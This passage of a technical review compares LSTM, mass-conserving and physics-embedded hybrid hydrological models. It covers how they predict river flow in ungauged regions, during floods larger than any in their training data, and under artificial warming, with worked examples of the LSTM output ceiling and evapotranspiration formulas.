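A larger successor from the same group has so far been tested differently. Ji, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct hydrologic response patterns and trends worldwide revealed by physics-embedded learning*, trained a hybrid on 4,746 basins, each smaller than 50,000 square kilometers, and added equations that carry water down the river network. They simulated 61 large rivers whose gauges they had not used. In the 28 rivers with less human influence, they report a mean absolute bias in yearly runoff of 32 mm, compared with 62 mm for one of the better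 established global models. Matching large rivers after training on small ones is an achievement. But the result is weak evidence on whether built-in physical structure helps in a region without gauges, because the small training basins may lie inside the large ones and the established models had learned from much less flow data.

### More data instead of structure

The rival explanation is that the LSTM fails in a new region only because its training data lack similar basins. Feng and colleagues' account of the American results partly supports this. They suspect that the hybrid's lead was largest in three regions because those regions have varied landscapes, which the LSTM could not learn once the regions were withheld from training. If this explanation is right, the hybrid's equations compensate for missing data, and a sufficiently diverse training set would make them unnecessary.

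Kratzert and colleagues (2024), who argue against training on single basins, give the strongest reason to expect this. The LSTM's accuracy rises with the number of training basins, while two process-based models, mHM and VIC, did worse when fitted to many basins together than when calibrated to each basin separately. The hybrid also learns from every basin at once and scores far above mHM, which suggests that LSTMs are not the only models that can gain from larger datasets. The older models' trouble with large datasets probably had as much to do with their transfer functions as with their water balance.

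In the same paper, Kratzert and colleagues separated the effect of the amount of data from that of its variety by splitting the 531 basins into groups and training a separate LSTM on each. Among groups of the same size, LSTMs trained on similar basins, or on basins in the same river system, did better than LSTMs trained on random mixtures. A single LSTM trained on all 531 did better still. So for rivers with gauges, the gain came from having more basins, and variety slightly hurt performance when group size was fixed. They tested each LSTM only on basins it had trained on, and note that the analysis doesn't measure the value of variety for ungauged basins, where it ought to matter most.

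They state that adding physics has so far only made properly trained LSTMs less accurate. This is hard to reconcile with the results on withheld regions, which Feng and colleagues had published a year earlier. One could reply that the hybrid replaces the LSTM rather than adding physics to it, or that a single LSTM trained on ten years of data is not properly trained. The second reply is partly convincing, but the 2019 paper had itself reported signs that physical constraints might improve LSTMs.

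If data can replace structure, the hybrid's lead should shrink as the training set grows. The hybrid led by 0.09 or 0.12 in median KGE on withheld American regions, where each model trained on several hundred basins. In the global study, where the models trained on thousands, it led by 0.06 in Europe and 0.03 in South America. This fits the prediction, but Europe and South America also differed from the American regions in climate, weather data and record quality. Neither study ran the better experiment, which would keep one region withheld and steadily add training basins from elsewhere.

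The argument has a practical limit in the regions that most need forecasts, because they have no gauges to add to the training data. An LSTM has to learn from similar regions elsewhere. Nearing and colleagues' LSTM did worse when whole climate zones were withheld from training, which suggests that even thousands of gauges may not help enough if they are all in different climates.

### How LSTMs use the description of a basin

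Under the data hypothesis, an LSTM learns from basin attributes how landscape affects flow, so it can treat a new basin like similar ones it trained on. Heudorfer, Gupta and Loritz (2025) tested this in *Are Deep Learning Models in Hydrology Entity Aware?* with three LSTMs on the 531 basins. All three received the same daily weather. The first also received 27 attributes, such as soil and forest cover. The second instead received the long-term means and standard deviations of its weather inputs, and the third received only the daily weather.

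In basins used for training, the LSTM with real attributes was clearly better than the one without any, and its median NSE of about 0.80 was close to the best published results. In randomly withheld basins, most of this advantage disappeared. The three LSTMs scored between 0.639 and 0.690, in the same order as before, and the one with weather statistics did almost as well as the one with real attributes.

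Heudorfer and colleagues suspect that LSTMs use the attributes mostly as labels. The network identifies a training basin by its particular combination of slope, clay and forest, and learns how that basin behaves without learning why. A new basin's combination matches no training basin. Rainfall and temperature still provide a good deal of information about the new basin, since they are related to its elevation and vegetation.

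They then changed the attributes to imitate deforestation. In 63 basins where clearing the forest should increase the flow, they halved the forest cover and lowered two measures of vegetation by 18%, while keeping the weather the same. The predicted flow rose by 6.9% on average, but it fell in 43% of the basins, even though fewer trees evaporate less water and a large review of field studies found no case in which losing forest reduced a river's flow. Only two of the five training runs showed a significant increase, so the LSTM had learned something about forests but could not reliably predict the effect of clearing them.

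This is a plausible reason for the LSTM's large loss of accuracy in withheld regions. A label learned for one basin may still suit a neighboring basin withheld at random, but when a whole region is withheld, the model has not trained on any neighbors. This explanation is a conjecture, because Heudorfer and colleagues withheld only random basins.

It is also unclear whether the hybrid would do better in the deforestation test. If its network lowers evaporation, HBV's water balance guarantees that more water eventually reaches the river. But HBV has no rule that fewer trees mean less evaporation. The network has to learn that from the same attributes and basins as the LSTM, and it could also learn to treat the attributes as labels.

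Better descriptions of basins may therefore help without any added physics. *Basin2Vec* (2026) trains a network to produce a numerical description of each basin, and reports that these descriptions gave the best scores in every group of withheld basins and with every type of forecasting network in its comparison.

### Evidence from another kind of structure

Both comparisons of the hybrid and the LSTM on withheld regions come from the group that developed the hybrid. Independent repetitions would be valuable, particularly with averaged LSTMs and a larger training set.

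Researchers outside that group have found that a different kind of structure helps. In *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space*, Shams Eddin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built the map of Europe's rivers into a neural network. The network divides the land into small cells, and at each forecast step every cell receives information from those directly upstream. This information is a list of learned numbers rather than an amount of water, so the model need not conserve anything. They compared it with the same model without the river map, and with one that combined upstream information in a more standard way. The map improved the forecasts substantially, most of all at locations without gauges.

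Part of this test favored the drainage map, because some of the flow data were simulated for Europe's flood warning system by a process-based model that moves water along the same map. Shams Eddin and colleagues also report the best results on measured flow, which avoids this problem. Unlike HBV's equations, a river's direction is known almost everywhere, including where nobody has measured its flow. The National Water Model's output, which did not help Frame's LSTMs in ungauged basins, is much less certain.

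## Floods larger than any in the training data

Even in a region withheld from training, floods may be no larger than those in the model's training data. But engineers who design dams and bridges also need flood estimates for storms larger than any on record, such as one that would produce a 1,000-year flood. An LSTM may be unable to simulate such a flood because its equations put an upper limit on its output. HBV and the hybrid have no such limit, though they may still get the size of the flood wrong.

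### Deriving the prediction ceiling

An LSTM's output is a weighted sum of its hidden states, each of which lies between −1 and 1. A hidden state adds the most flow when it is near 1 if its weight is positive, or near −1 if its weight is negative, and it always adds less than the absolute value of that weight.

Modelers usually train the network on rescaled flow, subtracting the mean μ of the training data and dividing by the standard deviation s. Converting the output back to millimeters gives

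$$Q = \mu + s\left(b + \sum_k w_k h_k\right) < \mu + s\left(b + \sum_k |w_k|\right)$$

The right-hand side is the prediction ceiling. Take an invented network with three hidden units, whose weights are 3, −2 and 1. Let b be 0.5, μ 2 mm and s 4 mm:

| Storm | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Predicted flow (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 14.0 |
| Large | 0.9 | −0.7 | 0.8 | 23.6 |
| Limit for any storm | 1 | −1 | 1 | 28.0 |

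Rainfall does not appear in the formula for the ceiling, so no amount of rain can raise the prediction above 28 mm. A regional LSTM uses the same output weights for every basin, so they all have the same ceiling. The ceiling is irrelevant in a dry basin whose worst flood is 10 mm a day, but it matters in the wet, steep basins that produce the most runoff for their size.

The ceiling on an LSTM's predictions depends on its learned weights and isn't fixed by its design. Larger weights would raise the ceiling, but training increases them only if that reduces the error over the whole training set.

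HBV's stores, by contrast, have no upper limit. With the release rates from the spring-day example, an extra 1,000 mm in the upper groundwater store would add 400 mm to the day's flow.

### A ceiling below floods in the training data

Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, trained five LSTMs, each with 64 hidden units, on 196 Swiss basins and averaged their predictions. The highest flow the LSTMs could predict averaged 73 mm a day. Flow exceeded that on 66 days in the training data, so the LSTMs could not reproduce even some floods they had trained on. One of these was a flood of 183 mm in one day on the Chli Schliere stream in August 2005.

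Those 66 days make up about 0.01% of the training data. Baste and colleagues suggest several reasons why training did not raise the ceiling above them. Large floods may involve different processes from ordinary flow, such as water running over the surface instead of through the soil, and fitting them could worsen predictions on the many ordinary days. Training with squared error also tends to make models underestimate floods, and measurements of extreme rain and flow are often inaccurate. The experiments could not show which reason mattered most.

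To test the models on larger storms, the researchers used design storms, which are rainfall totals that engineers expect once in a given number of years. They chose 201 very rainy days in 25 basins and replaced the recorded rain with 50-year, 100-year and 300-year storms lasting one, three or five days. They left temperature and other inputs unchanged.

The LSTMs never predicted more than 60 mm of streamflow a day, which they reached when 304 mm of rain fell in one day. Even 1,000 mm of rain a day for three or five days did not raise the prediction. Their theoretical limit was higher, but reaching it would have required every hidden unit to take its most favorable value at the same time, which did not happen.

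Predictions also began to level off well below the ceiling. The table shows how much rain and simulated flow increased between the 50-year and the 300-year one-day storm:

| Events | Rain | LSTM flow | Hybrid flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three with the most runoff | +39% | +6% | +51% |
| The one with the most runoff in each of the 25 basins | +43% | +25% | +48% |

In the three largest events, the LSTMs' ratio of flow to rain fell by roughly a quarter. Hydrologists expect this ratio to rise, or at least hold steady, as a storm grows, because more of the ground becomes too saturated to absorb water. The hybrid's flow rose almost in proportion to the rain, which is more plausible, though flow in a real basin might rise faster. The hybrid's highest prediction was 144 mm, below the largest flood in the training data.

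Nobody has measured the flow from these invented storms, so the experiment can't show how accurate the hybrid was. The storm totals also came from single weather stations, whereas the models had trained on rainfall averaged over whole basins. For the recorded rain on the same 201 days, the LSTMs were slightly more accurate, with a typical error of 1.08 mm a day compared with 1.22 mm for the hybrid. In basins that produce little runoff, the LSTMs often predicted more flow than the hybrid and showed no clear leveling off. The strongest evidence against the LSTM is that it could not reproduce real floods near its ceiling.

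### How the gates keep out new rain

Kratzert and colleagues had earlier traced the limit on an LSTM's predictions to saturation in its cells. The hidden state depends on tanh(c), where c is the cell's content, and tanh barely rises once c is large. Doubling c from 2 to 4 raises tanh(c) only from 0.96 to just under 1.

Saturation was only part of the explanation. Baste and colleagues counted a cell as saturated when the absolute value of tanh(c) reached 0.9. During one-day design storms, about 41% to 75% of the cells were saturated, and the share hardly changed as the storms grew. Even 1,000 mm of rain in a day did not saturate all the cells. The others could still have stored information about the storm, but the gates often blocked it.

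An invented cell shows how this can happen. Suppose that for P millimeters of rain, the input gate is σ(2 − 0.05P) and the new content that could enter is tanh(0.05P). The amount that enters is the product of the two:

| Rain (mm) | Input gate | Possible new content | Content that enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| 30 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

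If the training data contain little rain above 30 mm a day, these values may fit well. But the gate keeps closing as rain increases, so a 100 mm storm adds less to the cell than a 10 mm storm. The forget gate can make this worse by discarding what the cell already holds.

The three-day design storms gave the LSTMs' cells more time to fill. More of the cells became saturated, and the LSTMs' predictions were closer to the hybrid's.

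The LSTM inside the hybrid also stops responding as storms grow, but this does much less harm because the LSTM only supplies HBV's parameters, such as the fraction of a store that drains each day. If that fraction stays at 0.4 while the water in the store doubles, the flow still doubles. HBV's equations account for the extra water, so the LSTM doesn't have to extrapolate. The fixed parameters also explain why the hybrid's response was nearly linear.

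### Larger networks and more data

The data hypothesis suggests a remedy: train on more basins, including some with larger floods. Baste and colleagues tried this, and also gave the network more hidden units:

| Training basins | Hidden units | Largest flow in training (mm/day) | Ceiling (mm/day) | Highest prediction for design storms (mm/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss | 64 | 183 | 73 | 60 |
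| Swiss | 256 | 183 | 120 | 76 |
| Swiss and American | 64 | 299 | 115 | 84 |
| Swiss and American | 256 | 299 | 193 | 110 |

Both changes helped, and together they nearly doubled the highest prediction. Adding the American data helped even though the networks trained on both countries received fewer inputs. But the highest predictions were still far below the largest floods in training, and predicted flow still leveled off as the storms grew. More hidden units raised the ceiling more than they raised the highest prediction, so the ceiling alone overstates what a network will predict.

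Other changes to the LSTM helped less. Adding a penalty for the largest error during training raised the ceiling to more than 100 mm, but the predicted flow for the most extreme event rose only from 60 to 63 mm, and the median NSE in ordinary tests fell from 0.84 to 0.75. Replacing the final tanh with a function with no upper limit made training unstable. The sLSTM, a newer variant whose input and forget gates use an exponential function, had a lower ceiling of 66 mm.

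Baste and colleagues still think better training methods might solve the problem. They may be right, since larger weights could raise the model's maximum prediction to any level. But a higher maximum would not keep the gates open during an unprecedented storm, and training on data without such storms would do little to keep them open either.

### Tests that leave out the largest floods

Another way to test extrapolation is to remove large floods from the training data and then predict them. Because the models receive real weather, researchers can compare the predictions with measured flow. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues did this for 498 American basins in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events* (2022). They trained an LSTM and an MC-LSTM only on years whose largest flood had a return period of five years or less. They calibrated SAC-SMA, a traditional process-based model,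 separately for each basin on the same years, and used existing simulations from the US National Water Model.

The table compares two tests that used years between 1996 and 2014. For the first, the researchers trained the LSTM and MC-LSTM and calibrated SAC-SMA on 1981 to 1995 without removing any floods. For the second, they removed the large floods from training and tested only on years that contained one:

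| Model | Median NSE, all years | Median NSE, years with large floods | Median bias in the highest 2% of flows, years with large floods |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.71 | 0.81 | −17% |
| MC-LSTM | 0.72 | 0.77 | −24% |
| SAC-SMA | 0.63 | 0.66 | −31% |
| National Water Model | 0.63 | 0.67 | −20% |

Flow varies more in years with large floods, and NSE divides the squared errors by that variation, so the higher NSE scores in those years don't mean that large floods are easier to predict. Comparing the models within each test is more useful. The LSTM's lead over SAC-SMA was 0.08 in the ordinary test and 0.15 in the years with large floods, the opposite of what supporters of built-in structure would expect.

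Later descriptions of this result differ. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues write that LSTMs outperformed process-based models in extreme conditions. Baste and colleagues write that for the most extreme events the LSTM beat one traditional model but was slightly worse than the other. In the original results, the LSTM had a lower average error in peak flow than SAC-SMA for every range of return periods above five years. It also did better than the National Water Model for return periods of 5 to 25 years and above 100 years, but slightly worse for those of 25 to 100 years.

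The comparison with the National Water Model was also uneven, because government modelers had calibrated that model on data from 2009 to 2013, which fell within the test period, without removing large floods. The LSTM's slight disadvantage for floods with return periods of 25 to 100 years is therefore weak evidence for the National Water Model's structure.

However, the test requires less extrapolation from a regional LSTM than it appears to, because Frame and colleagues set the five-year limit separately for each basin. Suppose a wet basin has a four-year flood of 70 mm a day and a dry one has a 100-year flood of 30 mm a day. The LSTM trains on the 70 mm flood and may use what it learned from it to predict the 30 mm flood. SAC-SMA, calibrated only on the dry basin, has no such example. The training envelope argument therefore applies here too. The experiment shows that an LSTM can predict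 floods unlike any in a basin's own record, but not that it can predict floods larger than any in its whole training set.

### Conserving water was not enough

In years with large floods, the MC-LSTM's median NSE was 0.04 below the ordinary LSTM's, although the two had been nearly equal in the ordinary test. The MC-LSTM also underestimated high flows more. Frame and colleagues had expected it to help with unusually heavy rain, because it must account for all the water, while an ordinary LSTM can drop the excess. The MC-LSTM also has no fixed ceiling on the flow it can predict, which should have helped in this test.

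The MC-LSTM can conserve water without predicting a flood. If 300 mm of rain enters a cell that releases 5% of its content a day, the river receives 15 mm of it on the first day and the other 285 mm stays in the cell. The network can also send water to its sink instead of the river. Rain that the gauges missed may also contribute to low flood predictions.

This result seems to conflict with Hoedt and colleagues' finding that the MC-LSTM did slightly better than the LSTM on the highest 2% of flows. Frame and colleagues point out that this measure varies a lot between test periods. The earlier study also did not separate floods similar to those in training from larger ones, on which the two networks differed most.

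The MC-LSTM still outscored SAC-SMA, which also conserves water, by 0.11 in years with large floods. Frame and colleagues conclude that traditional flow equations cause larger errors than faulty rain and flow data can explain. But the MC-LSTM was trained on 498 basins at once, while SAC-SMA was limited to one basin's record with its largest floods removed, so SAC-SMA's lower score could be due to its equations, a lack of data, or both.

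### The LSTM and the hybrid on unseen floods

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues repeated the test with the hybrid, training both it and the LSTM on all 531 basins. The training data totaled 9,489 years across the basins, and the test data totaled 3,429 years, each containing a flood above the five-year level. The median NSE over the test years was 0.75 for the LSTM, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV, which was calibrated separately for each basin.

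They then compared 17,580 observed flood peaks with the simulated ones. The LSTM had slightly smaller errors for peaks with return periods up to 25 years. For rarer floods, the difference between the LSTM and the hybrid was smaller than the differences between training runs that started from different random weights. In comparisons across those runs and the three rarest groups of floods, the hybrid had the lower median error seven times, the LSTM had it three times, and they tied four times.

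None of the three models predicted the rarest floods well. For floods beyond the 100-year level, their errors were near 60%, equivalent to predicting about 40 mm for a flood of 100 mm. A study of more than 400 catchments in Central Europe also found that all the models it tested underestimated unprecedented floods.

These failures had different causes. The LSTM could not predict more than 83.9 mm a day, and its highest prediction was 78.9 mm. The hybrid did better than the LSTM on floods above the 100-year level in a group of basins in the wet Pacific Northwest. Seven of the ten basins there with the largest errors had floods above the LSTM's limit. Removing the large floods from training had made this problem worse, so an LSTM trained on the full record would probably have failed in fewer basins.

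The hybrid simulated floods above the LSTM's upper limit, but the assumptions it inherited from HBV still restricted their size. HBV's stores release heavy rain too gradually, and during intense storms the daily parameter β reached the end of its allowed range, so the network could not send any more water out of the soil. The LSTM did better along the dry center of the country, where short, intense storms run off the surface.

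### Why a newer hybrid did better

Song, Sawadekar and colleagues (2024) reached a more favorable conclusion about the hybrid in *Improving Physics-informed, Differentiable Hydrologic Models for Capturing Unseen Extreme Events*, published in final form as *Physics-Informed, Differentiable Hydrologic Models for Capturing Unseen Extreme Events* (2026). According to the summary on the MHPI research group's code page, *δHBV1.1p-hydroDL*, a newer hybrid did better than an LSTM on floods with return periods of five years or more, and its lead grew as the floods became rarer. For floods at or above the 50-year level, the hybrid's median NSE was 0.06 higher than the LSTM's, and its peak error was smaller in 80% of events.

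Several differences between the studies may explain why their results disagree. The newer hybrid adds equations for capillary rise, the movement of groundwater back up into the soil, and uses a different training loss. The choice of loss affected the hybrid more than the LSTM. This fits the Swiss experiment, where putting more weight on the largest errors barely raised the LSTM's flood predictions. Training a hybrid with such a loss can change its parameters so that it releases water faster, and there is no upper limit on the flow it can predict.

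Letting more parameters vary each day also improved the hybrid's predictions of extreme floods. Only β and γ could vary daily in the older hybrid, and Feng, Liu and colleagues had warned that more daily parameters might let the network bypass the physics. Song and colleagues found that the change did not reduce accuracy in new places and had little effect on quantities the model had not trained on. A little more freedom seems to have helped here, though how much is safe may depend on the equations involved.

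The studies also divided the data differently. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues scattered their test years through the period from 1980 to 2014, so a model could train on years both before and after a test year. Song and colleagues trained on years between 1995 and 2014 and tested on one continuous earlier period. They consider this a harder and more realistic form of extrapolation.

The results also depended on the software. The hybrid's developers reran the test with the same data split as Acuña Espinoza and colleagues. In the developers' software, even the older hybrid did better than the LSTM on high peaks, but the version that Acuña Espinoza and colleagues had built in other software did not. Details of training apparently affect how well the same basic equations extrapolate, so neither result should be taken to represent all hybrids or all LSTMs.

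The win in 80% of events is stronger evidence than the difference in median NSE, although one storm can flood many neighboring basins, so the events are not fully independent. Song and colleagues suspect that the advantage comes from conserving water and making flow depend on storage. The MC-LSTM's poor results suggest that conservation alone is not enough. The rule that a fuller store releases more water is a more likely cause, because it determines how the modeled river responds to a storm larger than any in training.

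### A faster path to the river

If HBV releases intense rain too slowly, giving the water a faster path to the river should help. *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation* (Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues, 2026) describes a hybrid model with such a path. The model can release water quickly from saturated ground, and when rain falls faster than the soil can absorb it, the surplus runs off directly. It simulates hourly flow in more than 800,000 stretches of river across the contiguous United States.

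A version without these changes, trained on the same weather data and basins, had a median NSE of 0.706 on the CAMELS basins, compared with 0.710 for the version with the fast path. The new equations barely changed this score, but they lowered the error in flood peaks for every range of return periods. The largest improvements were in small, dry basins and for floods with sharp peaks. The test shows that HBV lacked a necessary process and that a score for the whole record can hide a change's effect on rare events.

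An hourly LSTM had a slightly higher median NSE than the full hybrid (0.726 compared with 0.710). For floods beyond the 100-year level, however, the hybrid's median peak error was about 39%, compared with 59.4% for the LSTM. The hybrid's median error in peak timing was 3 hours, compared with 5.5 hours for the LSTM.

These figures are less direct evidence about extrapolation than tests that remove large floods from the training data. Yang and colleagues trained on 1991 to 2003 and tested on 2009 to 2018, without removing large floods from the training years. A 100-year flood in the test period would probably exceed anything in that basin's 13 years of training data, but the models may have trained on similar flows in other basins. The hybrid also used a different rainfall dataset from the LSTM and divided each basin into smaller parts. Better rainfall data could explain some of the hybrid's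 advantage, especially in small basins, where a storm may last only a few hours.

The new hybrid model also correctly simulated 159% more floods at or above the 50-year level than LSTM-TRoute, a nationwide LSTM system. But LSTM-TRoute scored only 0.457 on the CAMELS basins, far below the other hourly LSTM, so this comparison is weak evidence of what a well-trained LSTM can do. The comparison with the latest version of the National Water Model, which used the same weather dataset as the hybrid, is more informative. The hybrid correctly simulated 33% more of these floods, even though both models are built on physical equations.

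## Tests with artificially warmed weather

Researchers cannot check predictions for the climate of the 2080s against measured flows, as they can when they leave the largest floods out of training. Models that fit the past equally well can disagree widely about the future, and a water manager who wants to know how much a river will shrink has to choose one before anyone knows which is right. Perturbation tests therefore judge how a model responds to a changed input instead of how accurately it predicts flow.

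Warming the air without adding rain should reduce river flow, because more water evaporates. The main exception is a basin with glaciers, where melting ice can add to the flow until it runs out.

### Rivers that grew in the heat

Wi and Steinschneider (2024), in *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, built on their earlier experiment with 15 basins that drain into California's Central Valley. In it, they trained one LSTM on all 15 basins and calibrated three process-based models on them. The LSTM was the most accurate, with an average NSE of 0.86 in the test years, compared with 0.79 for the best process-based model. They then raised temperatures in the test years by 1, 2, 3 and 4 °C. In all three process-based models, the share of the rain and snow that reached the river fell in every basin, but in the LSTM it rose in six, although these basins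 have almost no glaciers.

Ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal this. Even a version of the LSTM trained on the 15 coldest years had an average NSE of 0.79 in the ten warmest. The LSTM also got the seasonal changes right, with more flow in winter and less in summer as snow turned to rain, but it got the yearly total wrong. In the process-based models, yearly flow on the Feather River fell by 16 to 26 mm for each degree of warming, while in the LSTM it rose slightly.

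The two researchers thought it very unlikely that a shift from snow to rain would make the river carry more water over the year, as the LSTM predicted. Such a shift might increase flow because rain runs off in winter, when little evaporates. But several studies of measured flow in the United States have linked higher temperatures to rivers that carry a smaller share of the rain. When the researchers ran the test with an LSTM trained on 531 basins across the country, the same wrong response also appeared in parts of southern California and Arizona that get hardly any snow.

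That larger LSTM made the mistake much less often. Its predicted flow rose with warming in 27 of the 531 basins, or about 5%, and 17 of those 27 had at least some permanent snow or ice, so a few of the increases may be correct. The lower error rate supports the view that varied training data can substitute for built-in physics. The comparison somewhat overstates the larger network's advantage, though, because all 27 basins were in the West and many of the other 504 were in the East, where the response seems easier to get right.

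Adding physics to the Californian LSTM had mixed results. When the researchers also trained it to reproduce the evaporation simulated by a process-based model, its predicted evaporation rose with warming, as it should, but its predicted river flow still rose in several basins. Nothing in the network required the two predictions to be consistent. Giving it simulated evaporation as an input eliminated every wrong increase in river flow when the evaporation came from SAC-SMA, but caused more wrong increases when it came from either of the other two models. As in Frame's experiment with the National Water Model, the value of the extra input depended on the quality of the model that supplied it.

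### Two formulas for the air's demand

A test that checks only whether predicted flow falls is easy to pass, because a 1% loss and a 40% loss both count. To judge the size of the loss, Wi and Steinschneider used a known weakness in some formulas for potential evapotranspiration (PET).

The Hamon formula calculates PET, in millimeters a day, from temperature and the length of the day:

$$PET_{\text{Hamon}} = 1.2 \times 29.8 \times D \times \frac{e(T)}{T + 273.2}$$

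D is the number of hours of daylight, T is the temperature in °C and e(T) is the vapor pressure of saturated air, which climbs steeply as the air warms. The Priestley-Taylor formula starts from energy instead:

$$PET_{\text{PT}} = 1.1 \times \frac{\Delta(T)}{\Delta(T) + \gamma} \times \frac{R_n}{\lambda}$$

Here R_n/λ is the depth of water that the energy in the day's net radiation could evaporate. The fraction in front of it depends on temperature through Δ, the slope of the curve e(T), while γ is nearly constant.

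If a day warms from 15 to 19 °C under the same radiation, PET rises by about 27% in Hamon's formula and about 8% in Priestley-Taylor's. Evaporating water takes energy, and a warmer day doesn't bring more sunshine to supply it. Earlier research had found that temperature-based formulas such as Hamon's greatly exaggerate the effect of climate change on PET and therefore on rivers.

In recorded weather, however, both formulas follow the seasons and, with suitable constants, give nearly the same long-term average, so a model can fit the past equally well with either. The test depends on this similarity. A model that has correctly learned how PET controls evaporation should lose much less water in the warmed climate with the smaller, energy-based PET than with the other formula's PET.

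### Four degrees around the Great Lakes

Wi and Steinschneider applied the test to 212 basins around the Great Lakes and the Ottawa River, using 141 of them for training. They calibrated three process-based models, HBV, SAC-SMA and HYMOD, separately for each basin. They trained three networks on all the training basins together: an LSTM, an MC-LSTM and a new variant, the MC-LSTM-PET, which also limits evaporation. They calibrated or trained every model twice, once with each PET formula. In basins and years outside the training data, the networks had median KGE scores of 0.71 or 0.72, while the process-based models, using parameters from a nearby basin, scored 0.54 or 0.55.

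They then added 4 °C to every day's temperature, recalculated PET and left the other weather inputs unchanged. The table gives the median change in mean flow. The last row shows the LSTM trained on 531 basins across the country and run on 29 basins near the Great Lakes. It takes temperature, radiation and humidity as inputs instead of PET.

| Model | With Hamon PET | With Priestley-Taylor PET |
|---|---|---|
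| Three process-based models | −17% to −25% | −6% to −9% |
| LSTM | Similar to the process-based models | −20% |
| MC-LSTM | Often a smaller loss than the process-based models | A larger loss than the process-based models |
| MC-LSTM-PET | Close to the process-based models | Close to the process-based models |
| National LSTM | −25% (no PET input) | −25% (no PET input) |

The process-based models lost roughly a third as much water with the energy-based formula as with Hamon's. The LSTM's losses were about the same with both, so it evidently wasn't using PET to work out evaporation. If the researchers had tested only with Hamon's formula, the LSTM would have looked as plausible as HBV.

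### Warm places are also sunny places

The LSTM's mistake follows from its training data. Suppose that evaporation really depends on temperature T and sunshine R, as E = aT + bR, but that in every record the two rise together, so that R = cT. A network that learns

$$E = (a + bc)\,T$$

then fits every observation perfectly. If the air now warms by ΔT with no extra sunshine, real evaporation rises by aΔT, while the network predicts a rise of (a + bc)ΔT. It has counted the effect of sunshine as an effect of temperature. No amount of data helps as long as T and R keep moving together in all of it.

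In real records, the link between temperature and sunlight is looser but still strong, with a typical correlation of 0.85 between daily values across the CAMELS basins. Wi and Steinschneider also compared pairs of basins with almost the same average rainfall. When one basin was 4 °C warmer, its river carried about 20% less water and its PET was about 20% higher, but it also received about 9% more sunlight. Warming a basin by 4 °C without extra sunlight would raise its PET by only 9% to 14%. A network that treats a warming basin like an already warm one therefore overestimates the increase in PET by a factor of nearly two.

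The national LSTM predicted the largest loss even though it had trained on many basins warmer than those around the Great Lakes, which is a serious problem for the argument from the training envelope. A northern basin gets the same amount of sunlight as it warms, so more training basins would help only if they included some of the few places that are warm but get little sunlight.

The national LSTM's loss of 25% may partly reflect its use of a different weather dataset and different inputs from the other models. But its inputs included radiation, so it had the information needed to separate sunshine from temperature and apparently did not do so.

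### Why conserving water was not enough

The MC-LSTM's water losses still depended too little on the PET formula, because the network can use temperature to set how much water goes into its unlimited sink. If the network has learned the wrong effect of temperature, it can send more water to the sink without violating the water balance.

The MC-LSTM-PET adds one line. Any water in the sink beyond the day's PET goes back to the river:

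$$Q = \sum_{k \neq \text{sink}} h_k + \max(h_{\text{sink}} - PET,\ 0)$$

Here h is the water each cell releases. Suppose the network sends 5 mm to the sink on a day when PET is 3 mm. Because the loss can't exceed PET, the basin loses 3 mm and the river gets the other 2 mm. If warming leads the network to send 7 mm to the sink while PET rises only to 3.3 mm, the loss grows by 0.3 mm instead of 2 mm. The network can still overreact to temperature on days when the sink holds less than PET, but the limit prevents the largest overreactions.

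The limit also made the simulated evaporation more realistic. The MC-LSTM's evaporation had median KGE scores between 0.53 and 0.57 against satellite-based estimates, and on some days its sink removed two to five times the estimated amount. The MC-LSTM-PET did about as well as HBV and SAC-SMA, which scored about 0.8. Part of the agreement with the satellite-based estimates is automatic, because they also use the Priestley-Taylor formula.

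The constraint that mattered here was a specific hydrological assumption that water leaves a basin only by the river or by evaporation. This seems reasonable around the Great Lakes but fails where farms divert water or where it seeps underground into a neighboring basin. The constraint also makes the model depend on the PET it receives. With Hamon's PET, the MC-LSTM-PET lost too much water, just as HBV did, so someone still had to choose the right PET formula.

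The extra structure also did not protect the network against every change. The networks received fixed descriptions of each basin, including its average temperature, average PET and share of snow. When Wi and Steinschneider updated these descriptions to match the warmer climate, all three Great Lakes networks, including the MC-LSTM-PET, predicted more flow at 15% to 40% of the sites, depending on the network and the formula. The national LSTM's predictions stayed stable under the same kind of change. Training on varied basins seems to have protected better in this case, perhaps because a network trained only around the Great Lakes has had little chance to learn how a different average climate affects a river.

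For other features of the flow, it is hard to say which models responded correctly. With energy-based PET, HBV and HYMOD mostly predicted that low flows would rise after warming, while SAC-SMA and the networks predicted that they would fall. The process-based models shifted the year's flow earlier by zero to 60 days, and the Great Lakes networks' typical shift was about a week smaller. The national LSTM's timing was closer to that of the process-based models, which suggests that it had learned more about snow.

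### Is the warmed weather itself plausible?

Three referees commented publicly on the preprint *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall-runoff projections* (2023). One of them, Daniel Klotz, a co-author of many of the main LSTM studies of river flow, recommended publication but objected to how the preprint framed the test. He argued that adding exactly 4 °C to every day while leaving sunshine, wind and rain unchanged produces weather that no basin has had or will have, so the experiment tests a model's physical plausibility with physically implausible input. Machine-learning researchers call such a change a covariate shift. Klotz wrote that his own group had not run experiments of this kind because they already knew that networks can't cope with arbitrary changes in how their inputs vary together. He thought the impressive result was how well a network with so little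 added structure did.

Shijie Jiang objected to the term "climate change" because a real change in climate also alters humidity, vegetation and much else. Jiang also thought the preprint paid too little attention to snowmelt. Larisa Tarasova doubted that the three process-based models were a good benchmark, since they sometimes differed from one another more than from the networks.

Wi and Steinschneider accept much of this in the published paper. Its title now calls the work a sensitivity analysis, and they warn that such tests may be unreliable for machine-learning models because the warmed inputs no longer vary together as they did in training. They recommend repeating the test with climate model output, in which temperature, radiation and humidity change consistently. They also checked whether uncertainty in the process-based models' parameters affected their conclusions and found that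 it did not, although this uncertainty was large for low flows. In the final version, they changed the preprint's conclusion that physical considerations "are necessary" for realistic projections to "may be necessary".

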